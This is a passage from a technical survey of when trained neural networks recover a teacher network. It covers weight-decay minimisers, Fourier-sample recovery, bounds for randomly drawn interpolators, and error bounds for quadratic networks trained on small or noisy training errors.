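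The results were less clear with ordinary training. Students with n + 1 hidden units were trained for 400 epochs with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and weight decay of 10⁻⁶. Their test error changed most sharply near n = 2d, but their distance to the teacher's weights showed no clear transition. Wang and colleagues note that training may have stopped at local minima.

### Perpendicular teacher units

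Akiyama and Suzuki (2021), in *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, give a guarantee for plain ReLU units at finite sample sizes. They assume the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its incoming weight vectors are orthogonal, so the teacher has at most d units. The networks have no biases, and the penalty is λ times the sum of |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖.

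The theorem requires a number of examples polynomial in d and m*. With high probability, for every small enough λ, the penalised minimiser is then unique as a function and uses exactly m* directions. The squared errors in its directions and output weights are of order m*λ² in total, so the minimiser approaches the teacher as λ goes to zero. The result holds for any student with at least m* units.

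To prove this, they set λ to zero and take the dual certificate with the smallest numbers pᵢ. Because the inputs are uniform and the units are perpendicular, they can write this certificate almost explicitly and check that it reaches 1 only at the teacher's units. They then show that a small λ moves these points only slightly. Both assumptions on the teacher matter. For instance, a positive and a negative unit with nearly the same direction almost cancel, so a combination with a smaller weight-decay penalty may approximate their joint output on the training data.

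Akiyama and Suzuki need a very large width only to prove that gradient descent finds the minimiser. Their method adjusts the step size to the norm of each unit, and the required width grows like exp(1/α²)/α, where α sets the overall step size. At α = 0.1, the exponential alone is about 10⁴³. The initial units must also cover the sphere closely, so their number must grow exponentially with d.

Much narrower students did well in practice. With d = 5, five teacher units and 100 examples, a 100-unit student closely matched the teacher, while students with five or ten units overfitted. In a two-dimensional run, student units that started near a teacher unit moved towards it, and those that started far from both teacher units shrank to zero. *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024) also uses a dual certificate to show that student units concentrate around the teacher units late in training.

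### Recovering images from Fourier samples

Labels at single points miss a narrow bump between those points, but other kinds of measurement do not. *Towards a Sampling Theory for Implicit Neural Representations* (Najaf and Ongie, 2024) considers a network that represents an image as a function of position and is fitted to the image's low-frequency Fourier coefficients, as in magnetic resonance imaging. Each coefficient is an average over the whole image, so adding a bump changes at least the zero-frequency coefficient, which is the mean brightness. Wrong interpolators still exist, because a wide student can match any finite set of coefficients with many different functions.

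The network computes sines and cosines of the position, with frequencies up to K₀ in each direction, and then applies one hidden layer of ReLU units. For a teacher with one unit, all Fourier coefficients with frequencies up to 3K₀ are enough to make the teacher the only minimum-norm function. In two dimensions with K₀ = 2, this takes 13 × 13 = 169 coefficients. The theorem uses a modified weight decay that replaces ‖w‖ with the norm of the unit's own measured Fourier coefficients, which roughly measures how much the unit contributes to the image. It does not cover standard weight decay, but Najaf and Ongie conjecture that this also works, and that frequencies up to 3m*K₀ are enough for m* well-separated units.

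*Sampling Theory for Super-Resolution with Implicit Neural Representations* (Najaf and Ongie, 2025) proves a result for wider teachers in a restricted case. The image is two-dimensional, the network uses only the sine and cosine of each coordinate at frequency one, and the teacher's output weights are positive. The penalty replaces ‖w‖ with the unit's average output over the image. Almost every such teacher with m* units is then the only minimum-norm function that matches all Fourier coefficients whose two frequencies have absolute values summing to at most 2m*. For three units, this means 85 coefficients.

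They tested both settings on random teachers, with a 100-unit student and ten trials per case, and counted recovery as exact if the mean squared error fell below 10⁻⁹. In the restricted setting, the highest frequency needed grew linearly with the teacher's width. With K₀ = 2 and the full set of features, standard weight decay showed the same trend for teachers with up to five units, but generally failed to recover wider ones. The experiment cannot show whether the teacher was no longer the minimum-norm solution or training failed to find it. Standard weight decay recovered these teachers at least as well as the modified penalties, which supports the conjecture. On more realistic test images, the modified penalties gave lower errors, by about a factor of ten on an image of dots.

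### Finding the minimum-norm solution

All these theorems describe the minimum-norm interpolator, which training may not reach. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) concludes that a ReLU network with weight decay has a favourable loss landscape only if it is very wide and its initial weights are large.

Two papers from 2025 change the method instead. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* starts from the same convex formulation as Wang and colleagues, but uses iterative hard thresholding, which alternates gradient steps with setting all but the largest weights to zero. With Gaussian inputs, this method recovers the teacher's weights exactly if few enough of them are nonzero and certain other conditions hold.

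*Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) raises the penalty on each unit to a power p below 1, which favours solutions with few units more strongly than weight decay does. On a one-dimensional data set whose sparsest interpolator has three ReLU units, training with p = 0.4 eventually found that interpolator, but training with p = 0.7, p = 1 or AdamW's weight decay did not.

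## Randomly chosen solutions: when most are good although some are bad

Weight decay biases training towards some interpolators. One way to study interpolators without this bias is to choose them at random. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the student's weights from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network fits every training example. The probability of choosing a given interpolating function is then proportional to the volume of weights that compute it. Guess and check is far too slow for all but tiny training sets, but easy to analyse.

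### The bound for a classifier

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that output a label, +1 or −1. The error is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh input. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn student labels almost every input as the teacher does. A random interpolator then has an error of at most about log(1/p)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

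1. A student with error ε or more labels a random input correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. It therefore fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn).
2. On average over training sets, students that fit the data despite an error of ε or more thus make up at most e^(−εn) of all draws.
3. Students that equal the teacher fit every training set, so at least a fraction p of all draws fit the data.
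4. Dividing, a random interpolator has error ε or more with probability at most e^(−εn)/p.
5. This bound falls below 1 at ε = log(1/p)/n and then shrinks exponentially. Integrating over ε gives an expected error of at most (log(1/p) + 1)/n.

Buzaglo and colleagues instead count the random draws needed to find a copy of the teacher. If each draw has probability p of being a copy, one almost always appears within a small multiple of 1/p draws. The procedure therefore in effect chooses among about 1/p classifiers, all drawn without using the training data, and the standard bound for a finite list of classifiers gives the same result.

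Suppose p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and n = 10,000. Then log(1/p) is about 693, and the expected error is at most about 7%. Guess and check might need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws to find such a network, but the bound holds whether or not anyone runs the search.

### Switching off the spare units

The value of p would be hopelessly small if a wide student had to match the teacher in every weight. Most of its weights can be arbitrary, however. Take one hidden layer without biases, and let each weight be one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. A student with m units equals a teacher with m* units if m* of its units copy the teacher's and all the others have output weight zero. The incoming weights of those spare units do not matter. This fixes dm* incoming weights and m output weights, so

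log(1/p) ≤ (dm* + m) log Q

With ten inputs, ten teacher units, 100 student units and Q = 32, this comes to 200 weights of five bits each, which gives exactly the p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the example. Counting all 1,100 of the student's weights would give 5,500 bits and a bound of 38%. Extra width still raises the bound, because each spare unit's output weight must be zero. With 1,000 student units, the bound also reaches 38%.

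This bound guarantees small error for typical interpolators but allows many bad ones. In the 100-unit example, at most about one interpolator in 10¹³³ has an error above 10%, on average over training sets. But at least 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ weight settings fit the data, so the bound allows about 2⁴⁰⁵⁷ settings with an error that high. The bound also doesn't imply that the typical interpolator equals the teacher, since a student that mislabels 1% of inputs has a good chance of fitting 100 examples.

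In deeper networks, a spare unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, so more weights must be zero to switch it off. Buzaglo and colleagues find that a scale factor on each unit, as in batch normalisation, reduces the number of zeros needed, because one zero scale and one zero bias switch off the whole unit. If the teacher has ten units in each of two consecutive hidden layers and the student has 100, matching the teacher fixes 1,010 of the roughly 10,000 parameters between those layers in a plain network, and 300 in a scaled one.

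The theorem assumes that teacher and student have the same depth and draw their weights from the same finite set. The activation must be zero at zero, which holds for ReLU and tanh but not for the sigmoid. To apply the theorem, one must also know, or assume, that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow the teacher would have to be for the bound to match the 25% test error of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. A teacher with 5% of ResNet50's channels per layer, or about 159,000 parameters, would have to label ImageNet perfectly. Nobody has found such a teacher, and no network of any size has reached zero test error on ImageNet.

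### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, a random student almost never equals the teacher exactly, so p is usually zero. For two-layer Leaky ReLU networks, Buzaglo and colleagues therefore require only that the student agree with the teacher on the training data, and they assume that no training input lies too close to a boundary of a teacher unit. For Gaussian inputs, they found that the smallest distance to a boundary was about as small as numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for quantised weights.

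Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the restriction to two layers. They consider ReLU networks with real outputs and weights between −M and M, and count a student as fitting the data if every output is within a tolerance τ of its label. Instead of exact copies of the teacher, they construct a region of near-copies:

- The copied weights may each vary within a small interval around the teacher's value.
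- The spare units get biases close to −M and only small weights from the copied units, which keeps them inactive.
- The weights leaving the spare units can take any value.

The argument now uses the share of weight space that this region fills in place of p. For a teacher of width m* and depth L* and a student of width m and depth L, the probability that an output on a new input is off by more than τ is at most of order m*L*mL/n, up to logarithmic factors and the input and output dimensions. The student may be deeper than the teacher. Interpolators with narrow ReLU bumps still exist, but they fill little of the weight space.

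### When almost every interpolator is exactly right

When the activation is analytic, such as tanh, and the labels are real-valued, exact recovery can be proved. Yoshida and colleagues get the threshold in their theorem by comparing dimensions. The student in the earlier tanh example has 100 units, ten inputs and biases, and adding an output bias brings it to 1,201 weights. If the teacher has ten units, the student can copy them and give its other 90 units output weight zero. The 990 incoming weights and biases of those 90 units can then take any values, so the settings that compute the teacher have dimension at least 990.

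Each example lowers the dimension of the set of wrong interpolators by at least one, so with n examples that dimension is at most 1,201 − n. From 212 examples on, it is below 990. A random point on the whole set of interpolators then has probability zero of falling on the wrong part, just as a random point on a plane with a line attached has probability zero of falling on the line. Wrong interpolators still exist up to at least 659 examples, as the earlier count showed.

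The draw must be from the exact interpolators, but guess and check never finds one when the weights are continuous. Yoshida and colleagues prove the weaker statement that weights close to an exact interpolator have small error with high probability. They tested linear networks of two, four and six layers, for which the threshold is one more than the number of teacher weights, however large the student. At each sample size they collected 1,000 randomly drawn networks with a training loss below 0.01, and the test losses were consistent with the threshold. For a convolutional network on MNIST they had to replace random sampling with the optimiser Adam, so that experiment is weaker evidence about random interpolators.

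### Random networks against trained ones

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The network had to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images using 2 to 32 training images. They confirmed that it could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test examples. But the random interpolators did much better, and about as well as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", that good solutions fill more of weight space than bad ones, so the bias of SGD is secondary.

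After normalising the weights, they compared networks from SGD and from guess and check that had similar training losses. They acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. Weights drawn from between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so once SGD has classified every training image correctly, the loss and its gradient are nearly zero and training stalls. They collected 2,000 LeNets by each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights of Chiang and colleagues, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard, smaller initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess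 and check stayed at 82.8%, because rescaling a layer does not change a ReLU classifier's labels. Running SGD from the networks found by guess and check also improved almost all of them.

Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but random interpolators of different widths did about equally well, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper random interpolators generalised worse, and deeper SGD-trained networks generalised either worse or no better, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. These effects need not carry over to other models. In matrix factorisation, random solutions provably get worse with width and better with depth.

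*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence that the architecture matters. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the results of Chiang and colleagues when they replaced the original loss with squared error, but not when they used an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

None of this tests the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues. With 16 examples, their bound on the expected error is below 50% only if a random network equals the teacher with probability greater than about 1 in 1,100, which is implausible for digit recognition.

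### More training data

Guess and check becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen images. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) therefore estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight is 1 or −1, so the number of networks is finite. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and tends to reject moves towards combinations that it already estimates to be common. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, its estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest runs took almost four weeks.

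The table gives the most common test accuracy among interpolators for the base model, which has about 76,000 weights, and the average accuracy after gradient descent on the full training set. Both datasets have ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Random interpolators | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
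| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally diminishes with more data. In their view, this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found typical interpolators to be as good as trained networks. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but it must do so whenever two methods both approach 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random interpolators went from making 1.7 times as many errors as trained networks to 2.2 times as many (last column). They narrowed the gap by both measures only on Fashion-MNIST. With 600 images, they were still 5 to 14 percentage points behind gradient descent across all three architectures and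 both datasets.

The derivation of the bound suggests that more data should help random interpolators because each new example removes some bad ones but none that equal the teacher. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volumes of minima directly and observed a similar effect. With little data, minima that generalise well exist but are too small to find easily. With more data, they become relatively large.

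### Steering training to a bad minimum

Even if bad interpolators fill a negligible volume, a training method can still end at one. This happened when Liu and colleagues trained networks on random labels and then used them as the starting point for training on the true labels. Building such a starting point requires only the training images, not their true labels or any other knowledge of the loss. Liu and colleagues note that separate SGD runs from ordinary random starts, by contrast, tend to generalise about equally well.

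The volume bound therefore applies to SGD only if SGD is not too much more likely than a random draw to end in the bad region. Suppose its chance of ending in any given set of interpolators is at most K times the chance under a random draw. Then step 4 of the derivation holds with an extra factor of K, which adds (log K)/n to the error bound. For n = 10,000, even K = 2¹⁰⁰ adds only 0.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' starting point shows that no moderate K covers every way of starting SGD, and nobody has established one for ordinary starts.

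### Noisy labels

If some training labels are wrong, an interpolator must reproduce them, so it cannot equal the teacher. Its test error may still approach the best possible level as n grows (benign overfitting), settle somewhat above it (tempered), or become as bad as guessing (catastrophic). *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for classifiers with binary weights, both for a random interpolator and for the smallest network that fits the data.

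A version of the volume argument shows where a constant error level comes from. Suppose each label is flipped with probability 10%. A network that fits the data must then contain the teacher and a correction for every flipped label. Recording which labels are flipped takes about 0.47 bits per example, so if the corrections take no more than that, the fraction of draws that fit the data is at least about p · 2^(−0.47n). A student that disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of inputs matches a noisy label with probability 0.9 − 0.8ε. For large n, such students make up a negligible share of the interpolators once 0.9 − 0.8ε is below 2^(−0.47), or about 0.72. The typical interpolator therefore disagrees with the teacher on at most about 22% of inputs, but the bound from this argument does not fall to zero as n grows.

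Madhow and Wang allow an adversary to shift k of the real-valued labels by a bounded amount. In their proof, they add a narrow bump to the teacher at each corrupted input and spread the bumps over the student's layers, so little extra width is needed. The error bound is then of order m(m*L + k)L*/n, again up to logarithms. If a fixed fraction of the labels is corrupted, the bound is at least of order m times that fraction, so for a student of width 100 it can be vacuous when only 1% of the labels are corrupted. The bound also grows with log n, so it guarantees a low error only over a limited range of sample sizes.

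## When the training error is small but not zero

Training usually stops before the training error reaches zero, and weight decay or wrong labels can keep it above zero however long training runs. For quadratic networks, a short calculation shows how far a student with a small training error can be from the teacher.

As before, let M = A − A*, and let R be the training error. On noiseless labels the student's residual at xᵢ is rᵢ = xᵢᵀMxᵢ, and R is the mean of the rᵢ². Let Φ be the table of quadratic features, with one row per example. Row i contains the squares of the coordinates of xᵢ and the products of different coordinates multiplied by √2. Let v list the diagonal entries of M and the entries above the diagonal, also multiplied by √2. Then Φv = r, the length of v is ‖M‖, and the length of r is √(nR). With at least d(d + 1)/2 examples, Φ multiplies the length of every vector by at least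 its smallest singular value s, so

‖M‖ ≤ √(nR)/s

The span condition holds exactly when s is positive. If R = 0, any positive s gives M = 0, but if R is positive, the size of s matters.

With d = 2 and the teacher x₁² + x₂², the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.01) satisfy the span condition, so every interpolator equals the teacher. If residuals of size 0.001 are allowed, the student's first diagonal entry can be too small by 0.001 while its output at the third input is too large by 0.001. The off-diagonal entry c must then make up the difference of 0.002. Since c affects that output only through the term 2 · 0.01 · c, it must be about 0.1. The training error is then 10⁻⁶, but the population risk on standard Gaussian inputs is about 4c² = 0.04, 40,000 times larger. Here s is about 0.01 and the bound on ‖M‖ is 0.173, while the actual value is 0.141.

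If the third input is (1, 1) instead, s rises to 0.66. Residuals of 0.001 then allow an off-diagonal error of at most 0.0015 and a population risk of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Both sets of inputs pass the test for exact recovery, but only the second gives a useful bound on the error when the residuals are small but not zero.

### Fragile recovery at the threshold

Random inputs cause the same problem when there are exactly d(d + 1)/2 of them. The table Φ is then square, and large random square matrices typically have a very small singular value. More examples add rows to Φ, which cannot decrease s.

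Centred squares illustrate how quickly this helps. Their population risk on Gaussian inputs is exactly 2‖M‖². If we replace the features with independent Gaussian numbers, standard results on random matrices give the largest possible ratio of population risk to training error. With D = d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, this ratio is about 1/(1 − √(D/n))² when n is well above D, and typically about 3D² when n = D. For d = 100, D is 5,050 and the ratio takes the following values.

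| Examples | Largest ratio of population risk to training error |
|---|---|
| 5,050 | about 90 million |
| 5,555 | 460 |
| 7,575 | 30 |
| 10,100 | 12 |
| 20,200 | 4 |
| 50,500 | 2.1 |

At the threshold, a training error of 10⁻¹² is compatible with a population risk of about 10⁻⁴. Using ten per cent more examples reduces the worst-case ratio of population risk to training error by a factor of about 200,000. The calculation ignores the PSD constraint, but this makes no difference for a full-rank teacher, because A* remains PSD after any small change.

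### A bound for every student

Gamarnik and colleagues prove a bound of this kind without replacing the features. Part (c) of their Theorem 2.6 proves it for the student that gradient descent finds when it starts below the energy barrier, and a remark after the theorem extends it to every student. The input coordinates must be independent, with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and n must exceed a certain power of d. Then, with high probability, every student with training error R has population risk at most a power of d times R. The argument uses only the linear equations for M, so the student can have any width and the teacher any rank.

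The powers are large. If no input coordinate exceeds d^K in absolute value, for some K > 0, the theorem requires

n ≥ d^(18 + 8K/3)

and the steps of the proof give a factor of order d^(11 + 2K) between training error and population risk. For d = 10, this means more than 10¹⁸ examples and a factor of more than 10¹¹. Gamarnik and colleagues note that only part (c) needs this sample size, and that it can potentially be improved. They say the same of the failure probability, which falls like exp(−c n^(1/4)) for a constant c.

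Most of the excess comes from the proof's bounds on the eigenvalues of Σ, the average of ΦᵀΦ/n over random inputs. The proof uses a general result of Emschwiller and colleagues, which shows that the smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant divided by d⁴ and the largest is at most a constant times d⁴. But the population risk equals vᵀΣv, so the explicit risk formula given earlier shows that the smallest eigenvalue is min{μ₄ − μ₂², 2μ₂²}, which does not depend on d, and that the largest grows only in proportion to d.

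With these values, the same argument needs only slightly more than d⁴ examples and gives a factor of order d. This figure also corrects a slip in the original proof, which bounds the length of a row of features by d^(K + 1/2). The assumption on the inputs gives only the weaker bound d^(2K + 1).

### Narrow teachers and positivity

With fewer than d(d + 1)/2 examples, s is effectively zero and the linear bound is useless. Positivity can still make a narrow teacher the only interpolator in this regime, which raises the question of whether positivity also protects against small errors.

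In the earlier example with d = 3, the teacher x₁² and the inputs (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, 0, 0), ‖M‖² is at most about 11 times the training error for any student with positive output weights, even though the span condition fails. For example, a student can add tx₂² to the teacher and reduce the coefficient of x₁² by 0.8t to compensate. Its residuals are then 0.2t at the first four inputs and −0.8t at the last, so R = 0.16t², while ‖M‖² = 1.64t².

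Kabanava, Kueng and colleagues (2015), in *Stable low-rank matrix recovery via null space properties*, prove this in general for plain squares of complex Gaussian inputs. If n is at least a constant times m*d, then with high probability

‖A − A*‖ ≤ C√R

for every teacher matrix A* of rank at most m* and every PSD matrix A. The constant C does not depend on d, m* or the width of the student. The same steps work for real inputs with different constants.

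The proof has four steps:

1. With this many examples, a matrix M that has little effect on the training outputs must have its size spread over many eigenvalues. If it were concentrated in m* of them, the residuals would reveal it. Kabanava and colleagues call this a null space property.
2. The student's matrix A* + M is PSD, and A* has at most m* positive eigenvalues. If M is spread out, most of it must therefore consist of positive eigenvalues, which raise the trace.
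3. The data nearly fix the trace. The average residual is ⟨M, S/n⟩, where S is again the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and it is at most √R in absolute value. Once n is at least 4d, the largest eigenvalue of S/n is very likely at most 49 times the smallest, so a large rise in the trace would show up in this average.
4. M can therefore be neither concentrated nor spread out unless it is small.

The same theorem bounds the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of M by a constant times √(m*R). The population risk on real Gaussian inputs is 2‖M‖² plus the square of the trace of M, so it is at most of order m*R. This bound has no factor of d, and the theorem requires far fewer than d²/2 examples when the teacher is narrow. But it does not specify the constants, so it gives no usable sample size for a particular d.

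The teacher does not have to be exactly narrow. If it has more than r units, the bound still holds when we replace m* with r and add a constant times the sum of the eigenvalues beyond the r largest, divided by √r. For example, if a teacher has five eigenvalues of 1 and 95 of 0.001, taking r = 5 adds a constant times 0.095/√5 ≈ 0.04.

The theorem does not carry over to centred squares, because step 3 fails for them. Gaussian measurement matrices resemble centred squares, and Kabanava and colleagues cite a result of Slawski, Li and Hein that fitting PSD matrices by least squares with Gaussian measurements is ill-posed below about d(d + 1)/4 examples. This agrees with the d²/4 examples that centred squares need for the teacher to be the only interpolator, even when the teacher has just one unit.

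### Early stopping and fixed weight decay

If the labels are noiseless and training stops early, these bounds apply directly. They describe the worst student with a given training error, but early stopping can produce one nearly as bad, because gradient descent is slowest in the directions that the data determine least well.

Suppose the teacher is x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + x₂², so that c = 0.1, and the inputs are again (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.01). For simplicity, assume gradient descent acts on A directly, starting from zero. The diagonal entries converge quickly. While c is still near zero, the training error can already be 7 × 10⁻⁷, but the population risk is about 0.04. The time needed to learn c is proportional to 1/s², so learning c takes about 4,400 times as long as learning the slowest direction would if the third input were (1, 1).

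Weight decay of fixed strength prevents exact recovery even with unlimited data and training time. The squared error is at its minimum when the student matches the teacher, so lowering an eigenvalue by a small amount δ raises the error only in proportion to δ². It also reduces the penalty in proportion to δ, so the total loss falls when δ is small. With unlimited data, each eigenvalue falls by λ, or to zero if it is smaller than λ. Proposition 4 of Martin and colleagues gives the resulting error, in which a teacher eigenvalue x contributes min(x, λ)². With λ = 0.1, a teacher with eigenvalues 1 and 0.05 produces a student with the single eigenvalue 0.9. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the larger eigenvalue contributes most of the error, even though only the smaller one is lost.

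In this limit the training error equals the population risk, and neither falls as n grows. With finite data, Martin and colleagues also find a positive error for every λ > 0, and exact recovery occurs only as λ tends to zero.

The meaning of "fixed strength" depends on how the loss is defined. Martin and colleagues average the squared error over the examples, while Erba and colleagues sum it. As n grows, the summed data term grows too, so a constant λ becomes relatively weaker and the error it causes can vanish. The values of λ in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

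### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, a very low training error is no longer desirable. If each label contains independent noise with mean zero and variance Δ, the teacher has a training error of about Δ. A student with a much lower training error must have fitted some of the noise.

Ordinary linear regression shows what can go wrong. With D independent standard Gaussian features and n > D + 1 examples, least squares has an average population risk of

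ΔD/(n − D − 1)

This becomes infinite as n falls to D + 1, because fitting divides the noise by the singular values of the feature table, and the smallest of these is close to zero when the table is nearly square. With fewer examples than features, the minimum-norm solution ignores directions that the data do not determine, so its risk can be lower again. The test error can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again as n grows. This pattern is called double descent, and it also appears when the number of parameters varies.

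Erba and colleagues find a similar peak for quadratic students with centred squares and at least d units. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, which is the largest number of noisy examples that the student can fit exactly. This threshold tends to the noiseless uniqueness threshold as the noise vanishes, and to d²/4 as the noise grows. For d = 100 and twenty teacher units, these limits are 3,400 and 2,500 examples. Martin and colleagues add that noise makes the threshold depend on the sizes of the teacher's eigenvalues as well as their number.

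In the example that Erba and colleagues plot, the teacher has width 0.2d and the noise variance is about a fifth of the variance of the teacher's output. As weight decay becomes weaker, the test error develops a sharp peak at the threshold. Unlike the peak in linear regression, it has a finite height, which their equations predict. The peak stays finite because the fitted matrix must be PSD. A linear model can fit noise with huge positive and negative terms that nearly cancel on the training inputs. A PSD matrix can do this only if it can grow without limit in some direction while leaving the training outputs almost unchanged, and above about d²/4 examples no such direction exists.

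Martin and colleagues extend these results to students with fewer than d units and follow the test error during training. For a student of width 0.4d, a teacher of width 0.3d and weak weight decay, the test error first falls, then rises as the student fits the noise, so stopping early would have given a better student. This overfitting is mild at small sample sizes and becomes stronger as n increases towards the threshold. Some overfitting occurs even without noise.

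They also find that stronger weight decay reduces the peak, and that with little noise there may be no peak at all. Weight decay can therefore improve the student when labels are noisy, even though it would rule out exact recovery if they were clean. Their equations match the simulations closely, but they could not determine exactly when the peak appears.

Another experiment trained a student of width 0.7d without weight decay on noisy labels from a teacher of width 0.5d. Below the interpolation threshold, the student fit every noisy label exactly, so its mean squared error against the true labels equalled the noise variance. Above the threshold, its training error became positive and rose with n, while its error against the true labels and its test error both fell.

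For very narrow teachers, Erba and colleagues give the rate at which the error falls. When the number of examples is much larger than m*d, the population risk is about

3Δm*d/n

for any fixed λ > 0 in their summed loss. Noiseless recovery of such teachers by vanishing weight decay takes 3m*d examples, so with ten times as many noisy examples the population risk is about a tenth of the noise variance. The factor of 3 has two sources. Estimating the teacher's roughly m*d free parameters from noisy data costs Δm*d/n. The other two thirds arise because the student must lower all its eigenvalues enough to remove the many small ones that noise creates, and this also lowers the teacher's.

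Noise also delays the start of learning. With weak weight decay and no noise, the network needs m*d/2 examples to do better than always outputting zero. Noise multiplies this number by one plus the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the teacher's output.

The decay with n requires noise that averages out. Kabanava and colleagues allow any errors in the labels, and prove that the PSD matrix with the lowest training error satisfies ‖A − A*‖ ≤ 2C√(mean squared label error). This bound does not improve with more data, and no method could guarantee an error that vanishes. If the label errors are xᵢᵀBxᵢ for some PSD matrix B, the labels are exactly those of a teacher with matrix A* + B, so no method can tell from the data whether the teacher's matrix is A* or A* + B.

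### Networks with other activations

By the capacity test, a ReLU or tanh student of unlimited width can have zero training error and still have an error of any size at a fresh point, so the training error alone cannot bound the population risk.

A tanh student of fixed width can also have a tiny training error and a large population risk. With enough generic examples, every interpolator of that width equals the true function, but the steep tanh bump described earlier has a training error of about 10⁻²⁹ and an error of 1,000 inside its slab. Making the bump steeper and higher reduces the training error further and increases the population risk. The weights tend to infinity as this happens, so this sequence of students never reaches an interpolator.

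If the weights must also stay within a fixed bound, a small training error does imply a small population risk. Otherwise there would be a sequence of students with training errors tending to zero but population risks above some positive number. Since the weights are bounded, part of the sequence would converge to an interpolator that is wrong, and there is none. This argument gives no rate, and the risk can shrink much more slowly than the training error. Consider the one-parameter family

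f(x) = θ(x − 1) + θ²x

with teacher θ = 0 and the single training input x = 1. The student's output there is θ², so fitting the label forces θ = 0. At θ = 0.01, the training error is 10⁻⁸, but the squared error at x = 0 is 10⁻⁴. In this family the population risk shrinks only like the square root of the training error, whereas in quadratic networks it is at most proportional to it once the span condition holds.

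For the ReLU networks of any width with bounded weights discussed earlier, a positive training error adds to the bound on population risk without being amplified. This is because the bound of order √(log d/n) on the gap between population risk and training error covers every network within the weight limit, not just interpolators.

*How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, by Zhou and Ge, gives a local guarantee for ReLU students when the inputs are Gaussian and the teacher units have well-separated directions. Once the loss is below a certain threshold, gradient descent with suitable regularisation aligns the student's hidden units with the teacher's. The result does not show that training from every starting point gets the loss below that threshold.

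A loss threshold that guarantees alignment must shrink at least as fast as the cube of the angle between teacher units. To see why, suppose the teacher has two units with incoming vectors w + εu and w − εu and output weights ½, where w and u are perpendicular vectors of length one. A student with the single unit max(w · x, 0) differs from this teacher only in a thin wedge around the boundary w · x = 0, and for small ε its population risk on Gaussian inputs is about ε³/(3π). At ε = 0.1 this is roughly 10⁻⁴, even though the student has only one unit.

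Another approach uses the gradient on each example. The gradient of the squared error with respect to wⱼ is 2aⱼ(f(x) − f*(x))x if unit j is active at x, and zero otherwise. At an ordinary stationary point these gradients average to zero, which can happen even when the residuals are large. But if the gradient is small on every example, the residual must be small wherever a unit with a sizeable output weight is active. An example that activates no student unit has zero gradient whatever its label, so it provides no information.

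Small residuals can force the boundary of a student unit to pass close to that of a teacher unit. Suppose three equally spaced training inputs lie on a short line segment, the middle one is on the boundary of a teacher unit, and no other teacher boundary crosses the segment. The sum of the teacher's two outer outputs minus twice the middle one has absolute value |a*|h, where a* is the unit's output weight and h is the size of the change in its weighted input from one point to the next. If every residual is at most ε in absolute value, the same combination of the student's outputs differs from the teacher's by at most 4ε. When |a*|h exceeds 4ε, the student's combination is therefore nonzero, so the student is not linear along the segment and the boundary of at least one of its units must cross it.

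With m(d − 1) + 1 such segments spread along the teacher's boundary, at least one of the m student units must cross d of them. If the midpoints are in general position and the segments are short enough, that unit's boundary nearly coincides with the teacher's. For a 100-unit student and d = 10, this takes 901 segments, or 2,703 inputs, for each teacher unit. The inputs must straddle boundaries whose positions are unknown in advance, so such a guarantee needs specially constructed or very dense data. The guarantee also covers only the student units that match the teacher. The others can still form a narrow bump between the training inputs, so even perfect alignment does not by itself bound the population risk.
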